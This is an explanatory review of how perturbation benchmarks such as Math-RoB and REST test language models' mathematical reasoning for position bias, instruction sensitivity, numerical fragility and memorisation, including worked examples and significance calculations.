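# Position Bias, Instruction Sensitivity and Numerical Fragility in Language Model Reasoning

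## What a perturbation test is and what it can show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. It picks each token using patterns it learned from a very large body of text during training. Researchers often use mathematics problems to measure how well these models reason, because most of the problems have a single correct answer that another program can check. But many of the problems and their solutions are public, so a model may score well because it can work the problems out or because its training data contained them or similar ones.

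Perturbation tests are meant to distinguish these possibilities. A researcher alters each problem slightly and compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered problems. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports three failures on a set of such tests called Math-RoB. Models answered earlier questions in a prompt better than later ones (position bias), gave different results when the instructions changed slightly (instruction sensitivity), and lost accuracy when the researchers replaced the numbers in a problem (numerical fragility). Yu and colleagues took these failures as signs that the models rely on memorised patterns. The strength of that inference depends largely on how the tests work.

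### Scoring a model on a mathematics problem

The prompt is the text that a researcher sends to a model. For a mathematics test, it usually contains the problem and a short instruction. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses a common instruction, which tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Some researchers also include solved problems for the model to imitate. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes eight.

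The model then writes out a solution. Researchers call the intermediate steps before the answer a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought, which can run to many thousands of tokens.

Next, a grading program extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the correct one. In one log that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published, the model gpt-oss-20b works through a geometry problem and puts its answer, 588, in a box. Below the solution, the log lists the correct answer (588), the extracted answer (588) and a score of 1.0. A wrong answer scores 0, and accuracy is the share of problems that score 1.

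Since only the final answer counts, a model can earn the point with faulty working. It can also lose the point with good working if the scorer extracts the wrong number. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, search the response for a set phrase followed by a number and, if they do not find it, take the last number in the text. A model that gives the right total without that phrase and then mentions a different number gets no credit.

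### The three problem sets

Most of the tests start from one of three collections, which differ a great deal in difficulty.

GSM8K is the easiest. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They say a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. In a short example, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, Natalia sells a clip to each of 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells in the two months. She sells 24 in May, so the answer is 72. Longer problems involve more steps of the same kind, such as adding up three milkings, subtracting what is left over and multiplying by a price.

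MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, drawn by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) in the *PRM800K* repository, and it has become a standard test. MATH itself contains 12,500 problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected from American high school competitions and graded from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest) across seven subjects. One quick problem in MATH-500 defines f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(x) = x + 1 and asks for g(f(5) − 1). Here f(5) is 7, subtracting 1 leaves 6, and g(6) is 7. A harder problem in MATH gives the equation x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1, and asks for the product of the real parts of its two solutions, which is (1 − √2)/2.

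The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder still. The Mathematical Association of America runs it for students who have excelled in its earlier contests. It has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. Researchers commonly use both of a year's papers, AIME I and AIME II, for a total of 30 problems. The opening problem in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems* asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b these numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7. The hard part is seeing that 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, which means that b + 7 must divide 56. The arithmetic is easy from there. Only b = 21 and b = 49 qualify, so the answer is 70.

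### Base questions, variants and edits

In a perturbation test, the original problem is called the base question, and each altered version is called a variant. Some researchers write variants by hand. Others turn the base question into a template, with variables in place of its names and numbers, and use a program to generate as many variants as they want.

An answer-preserving edit, such as new wording or a new layout, leaves the correct answer the same. An answer-changing edit, such as new numbers, alters the correct answer but should leave the method of solution the same. The accuracy drop is then

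accuracy drop = accuracy on base questions − accuracy on variants,

in percentage points. A model that scores 90% on the base questions and 80% on the variants has a drop of 10 points. Some researchers subtract the other way round, so that a loss has a minus sign.

Here is what happens to the clip problem under each kind of change.

| Version of the clip problem | Kind of edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
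| Alone, with 48 friends | None (base question) | 72 |
| Third of three unrelated questions | Answer-preserving | 72 |
| With an instruction to list the known quantities first | Answer-preserving | 72 |
| With an instruction to read "half" as "double" | Answer-changing | 144 |
| With 30 friends in place of 48 | Answer-changing | 45 |

A solver who understands a problem should solve it the same way whether it stands alone or third in a multi-question prompt. The amount of other work in the prompt depends on the design. Yu and colleagues label the questions and ask for an answer to just one, so the solver can skip the other two. Golikov and colleagues ask for solutions to all the questions and score only the last, so the solver reaches it after a good deal of unrelated writing.

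An added instruction can change only how the answer is presented, or it can change the problem itself. If asked to list the quantities first, the solver should list 48 and "half as many" and then answer 72. If told to read "half" as "double", the solver should answer 144. Someone who still answers 72 has solved the original problem correctly but disobeyed the instruction. Yu and colleagues change the problem in a similar way when they tell a model to treat every minus sign as a plus sign.

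With 30 friends, the solver should halve the new number, add the two figures and get 45.

### From an accuracy drop to memorised patterns

Anyone who understands the clip problem can solve it by halving the April figure and adding the result to that figure. This procedure works just as well when the problem comes third in a list or when April's figure is 30. So if a model answers the base question correctly and fails on the variants, it probably did not use this procedure to get its correct answer. Memory would explain the pattern. The model could have seen the base question, or something close to it, in training and reproduced the solution that came with it, which would not fit variants that resemble the training data less. Mirzadeh and colleagues give the best-known version of this argument, proposing that models try to replicate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning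 logically.

A model may have memorized an answer or a routine, and an edit that exposes one can miss the other. A model that had memorized only the answer 72 would fail as soon as the number changed, but one that had memorized the routine "take a number and add half of it" would pass every number substitution and fail only on an edit that made the routine wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both types of edit. One of its base questions asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited question has the three people give presentations in a specific order, and asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The wording is close to the original, but the original way of counting no longer works and the answer is 1/36.

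A drop in accuracy can have causes other than memorisation. Suppose that accuracy falls from 90% on 100 base questions to 80% on their variants. A slip in long multiplication and the reproduction of a stored answer both score 0, so the scores alone don't identify the cause. The drop is also a net figure, since the model may have gone from right to wrong on fifteen questions and from wrong to right on five. A researcher could make the drop bigger by choosing longer numbers or a shorter limit on the model's output, without any change in what the model has memorised. Researchers therefore need other evidence to tell memorisation apart from other causes.

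### Rival explanations and how to check them

New numbers can make the arithmetic harder. If April's figure becomes 86,374, the method is the same, but the model has to reach 129,561, with more digits to get wrong. As Golikov and colleagues point out, a failure after the numbers change may come from the reasoning or the calculation. One check, used by Długosz and colleagues, is to have the model write a short program instead of doing the sum itself, then run the program to get the answer. If the drop disappears, arithmetic was probably the cause. Another check is to substitute easier numbers. If long sums cause the drop, it should vanish when 48 becomes 20, whereas a model repeating a memorized 72 would still be wrong.

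Misread instructions matter most for the other two failures. A model told to answer only the third question may correctly answer the second instead. Comparing its wrong answers with the correct answers to the neighbouring questions can reveal this. For an instruction that changes the problem, the best control is the same altered problem written without the instruction. Yu and colleagues include this control by also writing out the problem with the plus signs already in place. A model that can solve the version with "double" in its text, but not the version with a rule about "half", has trouble applying the rule rather than doing the mathematics. Instructions about format raise a similar issue because they give the model a second task. If rewording an instruction without changing what it asks for restores accuracy, the wording caused the failure.

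Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can write in one response, and Golikov and colleagues count a response that hits the limit as a failure. That is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but a solution that stops halfway is weak evidence about memory. Cut-offs are most likely when a model has to solve several problems in a row, because the early solutions use up the tokens. Researchers can count the cut-off responses separately and run them again with a higher limit. They should also count refusals separately, because a refusal scores 0 too.

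Some drops in accuracy are due to chance. Many tests let the model pick its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Scores also vary with the choice of questions. A model that gets 80% of all such questions right would typically score between about 72% and 88% on a random 100 of them, and on a 30-problem AIME set a single question changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Researchers can reduce this variation by repeating runs and testing many variants of each base question, and they can use significance tests to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. A drop caused by memorization should persist when they repeat the test with fresh variants.

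Finally, the variant itself may be wrong. If a program changes 48 to 47, Natalia sells 23.5 clips in May. If it changes 48 to 30 but doesn't update the answer on file, the grader marks every correct response wrong and gives the point to a model that has memorised the original answer, 72. Mirzadeh and colleagues guard against such errors by attaching conditions to each template (for instance, that a number must divide evenly), reading ten samples from each template by hand, and rechecking any question that fewer than two models solve. The obvious test is to have a person solve the failed variants. If that person agrees with the model more often than with the answer on file, the fault lies in the variants.

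These checks can rule out a rival explanation, but they do not show that the model relied on memory. The most useful evidence for that is the content of the wrong answers. A model that answers 72 when April's figure is 30 has answered a question that was not in its prompt, and it is hard to see how an arithmetic slip would produce that number. Huang and colleagues look for such answers among the failures they record. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often a model gives the answer that the ordinary rules would produce. This evidence is weaker, because a model that overlooked the new rule would give the same answer. The 1/12 in the seating problem has the same weakness, since a solver who missed the words about order would also arrive at it.

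Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, delete the final question from a GSM8K problem and check whether the model still gives the original problem's answer, which they treat as a possible sign of memorisation. This evidence is weaker when the missing question is easy to guess. If the last sentence of the clip problem is removed, a reader learns only that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, but someone who had never seen the problem might well guess that it asked for the total. Researchers can also look for contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, to find out whether a model had the chance to memorise them.

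## Math-RoB, the benchmark that reported the three failures together

Yu and colleagues at Wuhan University and Nanyang Technological University released Math-RoB (the Math-Robustness Benchmark) in March 2025. It tests for position bias, instruction sensitivity, numerical fragility and what they call memory dependence, where a model guesses at information that a problem leaves out. All of its questions come from MATH-500.

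The models tested on Math-RoB, which include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini as well as DeepSeek-V3, are old by now. Later in 2025, *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* already described accuracy on GSM8K and MATH as close to the ceiling. The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that the leading models of 2026 score near the maximum on grade-school problems with swapped numbers. So the Math-RoB scores show how models performed in early 2025. The design of the tests still matters, because the inference that models rely on memorised patterns holds only if each test isolates the failure it is named after.

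### Six versions of the same problem

For most of the tests, Yu and colleagues used 40 algebra problems whose operators (plus, minus, times and power signs) or numbers they could replace. They wrote up to six versions of each problem. Their example is the MATH-500 problem with f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(x) = x + 1.

| Version | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(x) = x + 1. Find g(f(5) − 1) | 7 |
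| Change | f(x) = 2x + 3 and g(x) = x + 1. Find g(f(5) + 1) | 15 |
| Define | A rule to read every minus sign as a plus sign, then the source question | 15 |
| One-shot | The same rule with an example (treat a − b as a + b), then the source question | 15 |
| Number | f(x) = βx + γ and g(x) = x + α. Find g(f(ε) + α), where α is 1, β is 2, γ is 3 and ε is 5 | 15 |
| Delete | f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(x) = x + 1. Find g(_) | None |

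The Define, One-shot and Number versions all have the same answer as the Change version, so the Change version is their natural baseline. Comparing any of them with the source question instead mixes the effect of the rule or the letters with the effect of the new operators.

These versions make up three of the four datasets. Math-RoB-Define contains the Source, Change, Define and One-shot questions, Math-RoB-Number contains the Change and Number questions, and Math-RoB-Delete contains the questions with something missing. The fourth, Math-RoB-RoLo, covers position. Yu and colleagues put MATH-500 problems in sets of three, labelled them q1, q2 and q3, and told the model to answer only one. The published percentages fit groups of 167, 167 and 166 problems, which add up to 500.

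Because the new operators made the old answers invalid, Yu and colleagues built a new answer key. They pooled the outputs of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi and a model they print as "GPT-1-mini", presumably o1-mini, and checked by hand that the answers agreed. They later scored the same four models on these questions. This could favour the four, because a mistake that most of them shared would enter the key if the hand check missed it. The results show no large advantage, since the four models lost an average of 6.25 points on the questions with new operators, the same as the two models in the table that did not contribute to the key. With so few questions, though, a small advantage would be hard to see.

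Yu and colleagues count twelve models, ten of which answer questions. The other two are process reward models, which score each step of another model's solution. Of the ten, five are Qwen models from Alibaba, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, a rough measure of a model's size) to more than 72 billion. The other five are Skywork-8B, Kimi, GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

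Yu and colleagues ran the three smallest models on two graphics cards, using a search that tries up to five possible next steps at a time, scores them with reward models and follows the promising ones for up to 30 steps. They then applied five rules for choosing a final answer from the different paths, such as a majority vote, and kept whichever rule scored best. Choosing the rule after seeing the scores makes accuracy look higher, on average, than fixing a rule in advance. It can also help the base questions more than the variants, or the reverse, so a drop of a few points in one of these models means little.

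Math-RoB reports accuracy and a "drop rate", the accuracy drop defined earlier. For questions with missing information, it uses a separate measure, completion rate.

### Three questions in one prompt

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues illustrate position bias with GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from 75.8% to 72.8%. Both figures are averages over the three positions. The table below splits the accuracy drops by the position of the question the model had to answer. The base accuracy for each position comes from the same problems asked one at a time, and a minus sign means accuracy rose.

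| Model | Drop on first question | Drop on second question | Drop on third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 6.5 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi | 0.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-Math-Plus | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 2.4 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Average of the six models above | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Mistral reward model) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
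| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Mistral reward model) | 11.3 | 16.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork-8B (Mistral reward model) | 7.1 | 42.5 | 6.0 |

None of the six large models shows drops in accuracy that grow from the first question to the third, as they would if models handled earlier questions better. GPT-4o lost 5 correct answers on the first question and 11 on the second, but gained 1 on the third, where its accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.1%. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, losing 9 on the first question, 1 on the second and none on the third. On average, the six large models lost least on the last question. At most, these figures support a drop in accuracy of about 2 points when two other questions share the prompt.

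The big losses are all in small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 80.7% to 32.5% on the third question, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the model trying to solve all three questions when asked for one. They count a response that answers several questions as wrong, so the model could solve the third problem correctly and still score 0. Skywork-8B fell from 79.0% to 36.5% on the second question but only from 78.3% to 72.3% on the third. Yu and colleagues suggest that it follows instructions less well because it is not instruction-tuned, meaning it has not had further training in carrying out requests.

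That explanation is plausible, but it is about following a request to answer one question and gives no reason to think that the model had memorised anything. To test for memorisation with this design, a researcher would have to show that the model fails on problems it tries to solve, for example by grading the third answer in responses that contain all three.

Another weakness is that Yu and colleagues put each problem in only one position, so the first, second and third questions are different sets of problems. The separate baselines correct for one set being harder than another when the model sees the problems alone, but they can't show whether the model would have done worse on a particular problem in another position. Rotating every problem through all three positions would show this. In a harder design, where a model has to solve every problem in the prompt, Golikov and colleagues did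 find that open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) lost accuracy on later problems.

### New operators or new instructions?

The evidence for instruction sensitivity is ambiguous because the abstract and a table describe what appear to be the same results differently. In the abstract, Yu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 5.0 to 7.5 points in the Qwen2.5 series and by 5.0 points in DeepSeek-V3 "with auxiliary guidance", meaning extra instructions. These figures match a table of source and variant scores for six models. But the table's caption describes the results as "after changing operators", and its second column is headed "Change", their name for questions with rewritten operators and no added instruction.

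If the column does contain Change questions, the models had no rule to follow, and the drops show only that they did worse on new problems. Those problems may be harder. For example, changing the minus to a plus in x² − 9 = 0 replaces two easy solutions, 3 and −3, with no real solution. Memorised answers could also cause a drop, but Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers were the answers to the original problems, which would help to tell these causes apart.

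The heading might instead be a loose label for the Define questions, which do contain a rule. In that case the drops reflect both the difficulty of the rule and the difficulty of the altered problem. Separating the two would require Change scores for the same models, which the table does not include. The discussion supports the literal meaning, since Yu and colleagues write there that most models declined on the "Change question dataset".

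When models received a rule, larger ones followed it more reliably, and an example of the rule in use helped. Smaller models often applied the rule only once. In a problem with stacked powers, where the rule was to read the power sign as a multiplication sign, they replaced the first sign but not the next.

Yu and colleagues used one safeguard to limit the influence of instruction-following, checking by hand whether each model had replaced at least one operator. A model that changes only one of the two minus signs in the f and g problem passes this check but gets 13 or 9, depending on which sign it changed, instead of 15. The check therefore fails to exclude many of the errors it was meant to catch, which are errors in applying a rule. These errors could come from carelessness with an unusual instruction or from a strong habit of reading a minus sign as subtraction. Such a habit is a learned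 pattern, but it is far more general than a memory of a particular problem.

### Greek letters in place of numbers

To test numerical fragility, Yu and colleagues replaced the numbers with Greek letters and gave the value of each letter in a key. The model has to look up each letter and put its value back. The values did not change, unlike in the clip problem with 30 friends, so the Number question in the table of versions has the same answer as the Change question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) incorrectly describes the letters as replacing the operators.

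The reported drops are also inconsistent. GPT-4o falls by 15 points, from 97.5% to 82.5%, in the abstract and results table, but by 5 points in the introduction.

The baseline is a larger problem. Yu and colleagues write that they made the Number questions from the Change questions and used these two sets to study numerical fragility. But their table compares the variant scores with scores on the source questions, so the drops include the effect of the new operators. The second column of the operator table gives the missing baseline, the Change scores, if its heading is accurate. Each score is a percentage of 40 questions, so it converts exactly into a number of correct answers.

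| Model | Source questions | After new operators | After Greek letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39 | 36 | 37 |
| Qwen-Max | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 34 | 33 |
| o1-mini | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| Kimi | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 37 | 39 |
| Total out of 240 | 226 | 211 | 214 |

On this comparison, the six models together got three more answers right when letters replaced the numbers. GPT-4o lost one correct answer to the letters and five to the operators. Yu and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from the two tables and depend on their description of how they made the questions. If they instead put the letters straight into the source questions, the models lost 12 correct answers out of 240, or 5 percentage points, half of them by GPT-4o.

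The calculation does fit the statement in the paper's conclusion that Math-RoB-Number "shows robustness to numerical and character substitutions". But according to the abstract, substitution "sharply reduces accuracy" on the same test.

### How much forty questions can show

With 40 questions, each is worth 2.5 points, so a seemingly large drop can come from a few answers. GPT-4o's 15-point drop, the largest in either table, amounts to six questions. o1-mini's drop from 97.5% to 92.5%, which Yu and colleagues also cite in the abstract, amounts to two questions.

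A sign test estimates how likely a drop like this would be by chance. It uses only the questions where the model's answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the edit made no difference, the two kinds of change would be equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

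GPT-4o got 39 of the 40 source questions right, so it had only one wrong answer that could turn into a right one. That leaves two ways to end up with 33. In the first, six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, which gives

p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 2/64 ≈ 0.031.

In the second, seven answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. Out of the 256 equally likely outcomes for eight coin tosses, nine have at most one head, so

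p = 2 × 9/256 ≈ 0.070.

The published totals are consistent with both p-values, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Even the lower one is weak evidence, because GPT-4o had the largest drop of the six models in the table. A cautious analyst would account for the six comparisons by dividing the threshold by six, to about 0.008. No other model's drop comes close to significance. In the operator table, GPT-4o lost five answers, which gives a p-value of at least 0.0625, and no other model lost more than three.

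The base questions were also unusually easy. GPT-4o scored 97.5% on them, compared with 75.8% on all of MATH-500. With only one wrong answer, it had almost no room to improve, so any change in difficulty, or random variation between runs, would tend to lower its score.

The position results rest on many more questions. GPT-4o had a net loss of 15 answers out of 500, which would be significant at the 0.05 level if up to about 50 answers changed (32 one way and 17 the other, for example), but not if many more did. Researchers can settle this by publishing the test. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) does so for 16 comparisons of 150 problems each, using an exact McNemar test, which is the same calculation under another name, and corrects for the number of comparisons.

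### Questions with something missing

Yu and colleagues rely most on the last dataset for their claim about memory. They deleted a key number or part of the task from each problem and recorded the completion rate, which is how often the model filled the gap in its first answer. Kimi had the lowest rate at 18%, followed by GPT-4o at 50%, DeepSeek-V3 at 53%, Qwen2.5-1.5B at 56%, Qwen2.5-7B at 68% and Skywork-8B at 74%.

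Two of these rates are impossible with 40 questions, since 56% would be 22.4 answers and 74% would be 29.6. They could be averages over the two reward models, because 45 and 59 out of 80 come to about 56% and 74%, but Yu and colleagues do not say that they averaged.

The Math-RoB paper proposes that the models fill gaps because they saw similar problems, or the same ones, in training, and it says the smaller open models mostly retrieve sequences from memory. MATH-500 is public, so models may have trained on its problems. But a completion rate does not show that they recalled them, because it counts any value that fills the gap, not only the deleted one.

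One of their own examples illustrates the difference. The problem asks for the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 12, which is 78, is divided by a number that they deleted. One response used 7 without comment and got 1. Another pointed out that the problem gave no divisor, assumed 10 as the most common choice, and got 8. Since the divisors differ, at most one response can have recalled the original. The completion rate counts both if its definition is read literally.

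A model can also guess missing information from the rest of the text. In the f and g problem, the Delete version asks for g of a blank. Someone who had never seen the original might notice that the problem defines f but never uses it, and work out g(f(x)), which is 2x − 2. A response that supplied f(5) − 1 and answered 7 would be much stronger evidence of recall, because nothing left in the question suggests 5. Some gaps may not need a guess at all, since Yu and colleagues describe the deletions as making only some of the questions unsolvable or incomplete.

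Models may also fill a gap because they treat every question as one that has an answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary fact from problems in GSM8K and MATH-500. They also paired the text of one problem with the question from another in SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. GPT-4o either pointed out the missing fact and declined to answer, or asked for the fact, in 96.3% of the SVAMP cases, 46.9% of those from GSM8K and 15.4% of those from MATH-500. Difficulty is the obvious explanation, since a reader can see at a glance that a question about pencils doesn't belong with a story about cookies. Memory could also explain the pattern, because a mismatched story and question resemble nothing in the training data.

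Their results for reasoning models are harder to explain by memory. In 95.5% of its responses to the GSM8K problems with a missing fact, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote at some point that the problem might be unsolvable, but it declined to answer in only 16.5%. If the model were simply reproducing a stored solution, we would not expect it to express doubt so often first. Yu and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. Kimi and DeepSeek-V3 occasionally remarked on the missing information partway through a solution and then compensated for it.

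Madiraju asked four small and medium-sized models about quantities that a GSM8K problem didn't supply, and added a premise that he had made up. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, one model replied that the total in dollars could not be determined, but when told that Jones sold each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Across the four models, the share of responses that flagged the problem as unanswerable was 8 to 30 points lower with a usable premise than with a useless one. Madiraju notes that going along with a premise the asker has stated is normal in conversation. His prompt supplied the price, whereas the models in Math-RoB had to supply the missing value themselves. That is a further step, but the same tendency to produce an answer could lead to it.

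A single completion rate therefore covers several kinds of behaviour. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) separates them into silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption, giving an answer that depends on the unknown value, asking for that value, and declining to answer. Only silent invention closely resembles recall, and even that can be a guess. The high rates may also reflect the models of the time, since *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found that four models flagged missing information in 92% to 95% of cases.

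Sun and colleagues checked for recall more directly, by comparing the answer to the incomplete problem with the answer to the original. Every model they tested still matched the original answer 20% to 40% of the time, though some of the deleted questions would have been easy to guess. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, removed a necessary number, such as a taxpayer's income, from 78 US tax cases, which leaves much less to guess from. The four models that were most accurate on the complete cases came within 10% of the original answer less than 2% of the time, and mostly declined to answer. However, the prompt explicitly allowed the models to return no answer, and tax cases differ from MATH-500 problems, so this result doesn't rule out recall by the Math-RoB models. Comparing those models' answers to the 40 deleted questions with the original answers would have shown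 how often they restored what Yu and colleagues had removed.

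## Experiments that put several questions in one prompt

In Math-RoB's position test, a model received three questions and had to answer only one. Most researchers who put several questions in a prompt ask for all the answers, which tests a different ability.

A model that must answer only question k has to find that question and ignore the others, then write a single solution much as it would if it had seen the question alone. If its accuracy depends on k, it is probably making selection errors, for example answering the wrong question, answering several, or using a number from a nearby question. This design gives little information about how models handle long stretches of work, because the model has to solve only one question.

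A model that must answer every question in a prompt does not choose among them. It usually answers them in order, so by the third question it has written two other solutions and used part of its token limit. Lower scores on later questions are then a sign of trouble with sustained work, though the model could have stopped early, run out of tokens, carried something over from an earlier problem or made more mistakes.

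Neither design changes the questions, which limits what they can show about memorisation. A model that had memorised the answer to an AIME problem could in principle give it whether the problem came first or fifth. Recall might fail if it needs a prompt that looks like the training data, where a problem often stands alone. That would lower accuracy at every position, including the first, with no obvious reason for the loss to grow towards the end of the list.

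### Batches of easy questions

Researchers first put several questions in one prompt to save money. Prompts often began with a dozen solved examples, and users paid for those tokens again with every question. In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) let up to six questions share one set of 12 examples, which cut the cost by up to a factor of five. On GSM8K, OpenAI's Codex model scored 55.7% when given the questions one at a time and 58.7% when given them in batches.

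That gain amounts to nine problems out of 300. It also overstates the benefit of batching, because Cheng and colleagues report the batch size that scored best on each dataset. Even so, accuracy fell on six of their ten datasets, and the average across all ten fell by about one point. Accuracy usually declined as batches grew, and it dropped markedly at six questions per batch on four of the five datasets where they varied the size. Among other models tested on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained 5.7 points from batching and GPT-4 lost 3.

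Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) studied position directly in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*. They gave seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, up to 100 short texts in one prompt and asked them to label each one, for example as expressing a positive or negative opinion. Average accuracy was 75.5% for texts shown one at a time and 72.3% for texts in batches.

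Wang and colleagues also compared which labels the models' errors fell on in the two settings, for 180 combinations of model, dataset and batch size. The distribution of errors across labels differed significantly in only 9 of them (5%), the rate expected by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. They then plotted how errors accumulated from the first text in the list to the last, and saw no clear position bias.

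### Competition problems in rotation

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with harder questions. They took problems from seven public tests, put several in each prompt and told the model to answer them one by one.

Their construction fixes a weakness of Math-RoB, where each position held a different set of problems. Suppose a test has four questions, A to D, and each prompt holds three. The prompts are ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB, with the list starting again from A when it runs out. Every question then appears three times, once in each position, so no position has harder questions than another. If the test has N questions and each prompt holds s of them, there are N prompts and

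accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/s) × Σⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if the model gets the j-th question in prompt i right and 0 if it does not. In the example the model gives 12 answers, and 9 right answers would make 75%.

Pan and colleagues tested 34 models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used up to 12 questions per prompt for GSM8K, nine for MATH-500 and five for AIME, and averaged accuracy over all prompt sizes above one question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 barely changed on GSM8K, from 96.20% with single questions to an average of 96.16% with several, but on AIME 2024 it fell 29 points, from 81.66% to 52.49%. The table shows how accuracy on AIME 2024 fell with each added question.

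| Model | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 31.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.3% | 62.5% | 53.9% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 65.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.9% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 48.5% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.2% | 35.0% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 5.8% |

Some of these figures are less precise than they look. Pan and colleagues report averaging eight runs on the small tests, but all of DeepSeek-R1's scores on multi-question AIME prompts match whole numbers of correct answers in a single run (47 out of 150 with five questions per prompt). The summary table's averages for o4-mini and Gemini are also lower than the averages of the figures above. Both problems are far too small to explain the drops in scores.

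Models were most accurate on the earliest questions at every prompt size, and their accuracy on later questions tended to fall as the prompts grew. Since every question appeared in every position, differences in difficulty cannot explain this pattern.

### What goes wrong on the later questions

Pan and colleagues sorted the errors on AIME 2024 into six types: hitting the output limit, repeating endlessly, ignoring the answer format, skipping a question, working out an answer but misreporting it in the closing summary, and reasoning badly. For DeepSeek-R1, skipped questions and bad reasoning together came to 42%, probably of all answers, since R1 got 47.5% of them wrong and the other types were rare. Light-R1-7B, a much smaller model, more often repeated itself or hit the limit.

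Skipping a question is the reverse of the small models' error in Math-RoB. A skipped question scores 0, even though the model might have solved it. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a model works through the first of two problems, answers 996 and stops.

Some of the drop comes from the scoring. Pan and colleagues used a program that looks for boxed answers. When they had another language model find the answers instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on multi-question MATH-500 prompts rose from 88.97% to 92.18%. Its single-question score was 94.60%, so the change removed more than half of the drop, although it might also have raised the single-question score a little.

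Token use differed between strong and weak models. DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Nano, which coped relatively well, wrote less about the first question when others followed it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote at great length about the first question, which Pan and colleagues believe left too little room for the rest. But when they raised the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens for the 7B and 32B distilled models, accuracy changed by less than a point on each of five tests, which is evidence against lack of room as the main cause. A long first solution may do harm in other ways, for example by drawing the model into loops or distracting it from the remaining questions.

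Models also scored higher when the easy questions came first than when the hard ones did. Pan and colleagues suggest that a hard opening question leads to long, redundant reasoning.

Training a model to reason briefly made it much more accurate on prompts with several problems. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which was trained this way, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B both scored 83.4% on single MATH-500 problems. With nine problems in a prompt, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max scored 67.1% and the distilled model scored 22.4%. Extra training for accuracy alone hurt AReaL-boba-RL-7B on nine-problem prompts, where it trailed the 7B distilled model by 11 points despite beating it by 2 on single problems.

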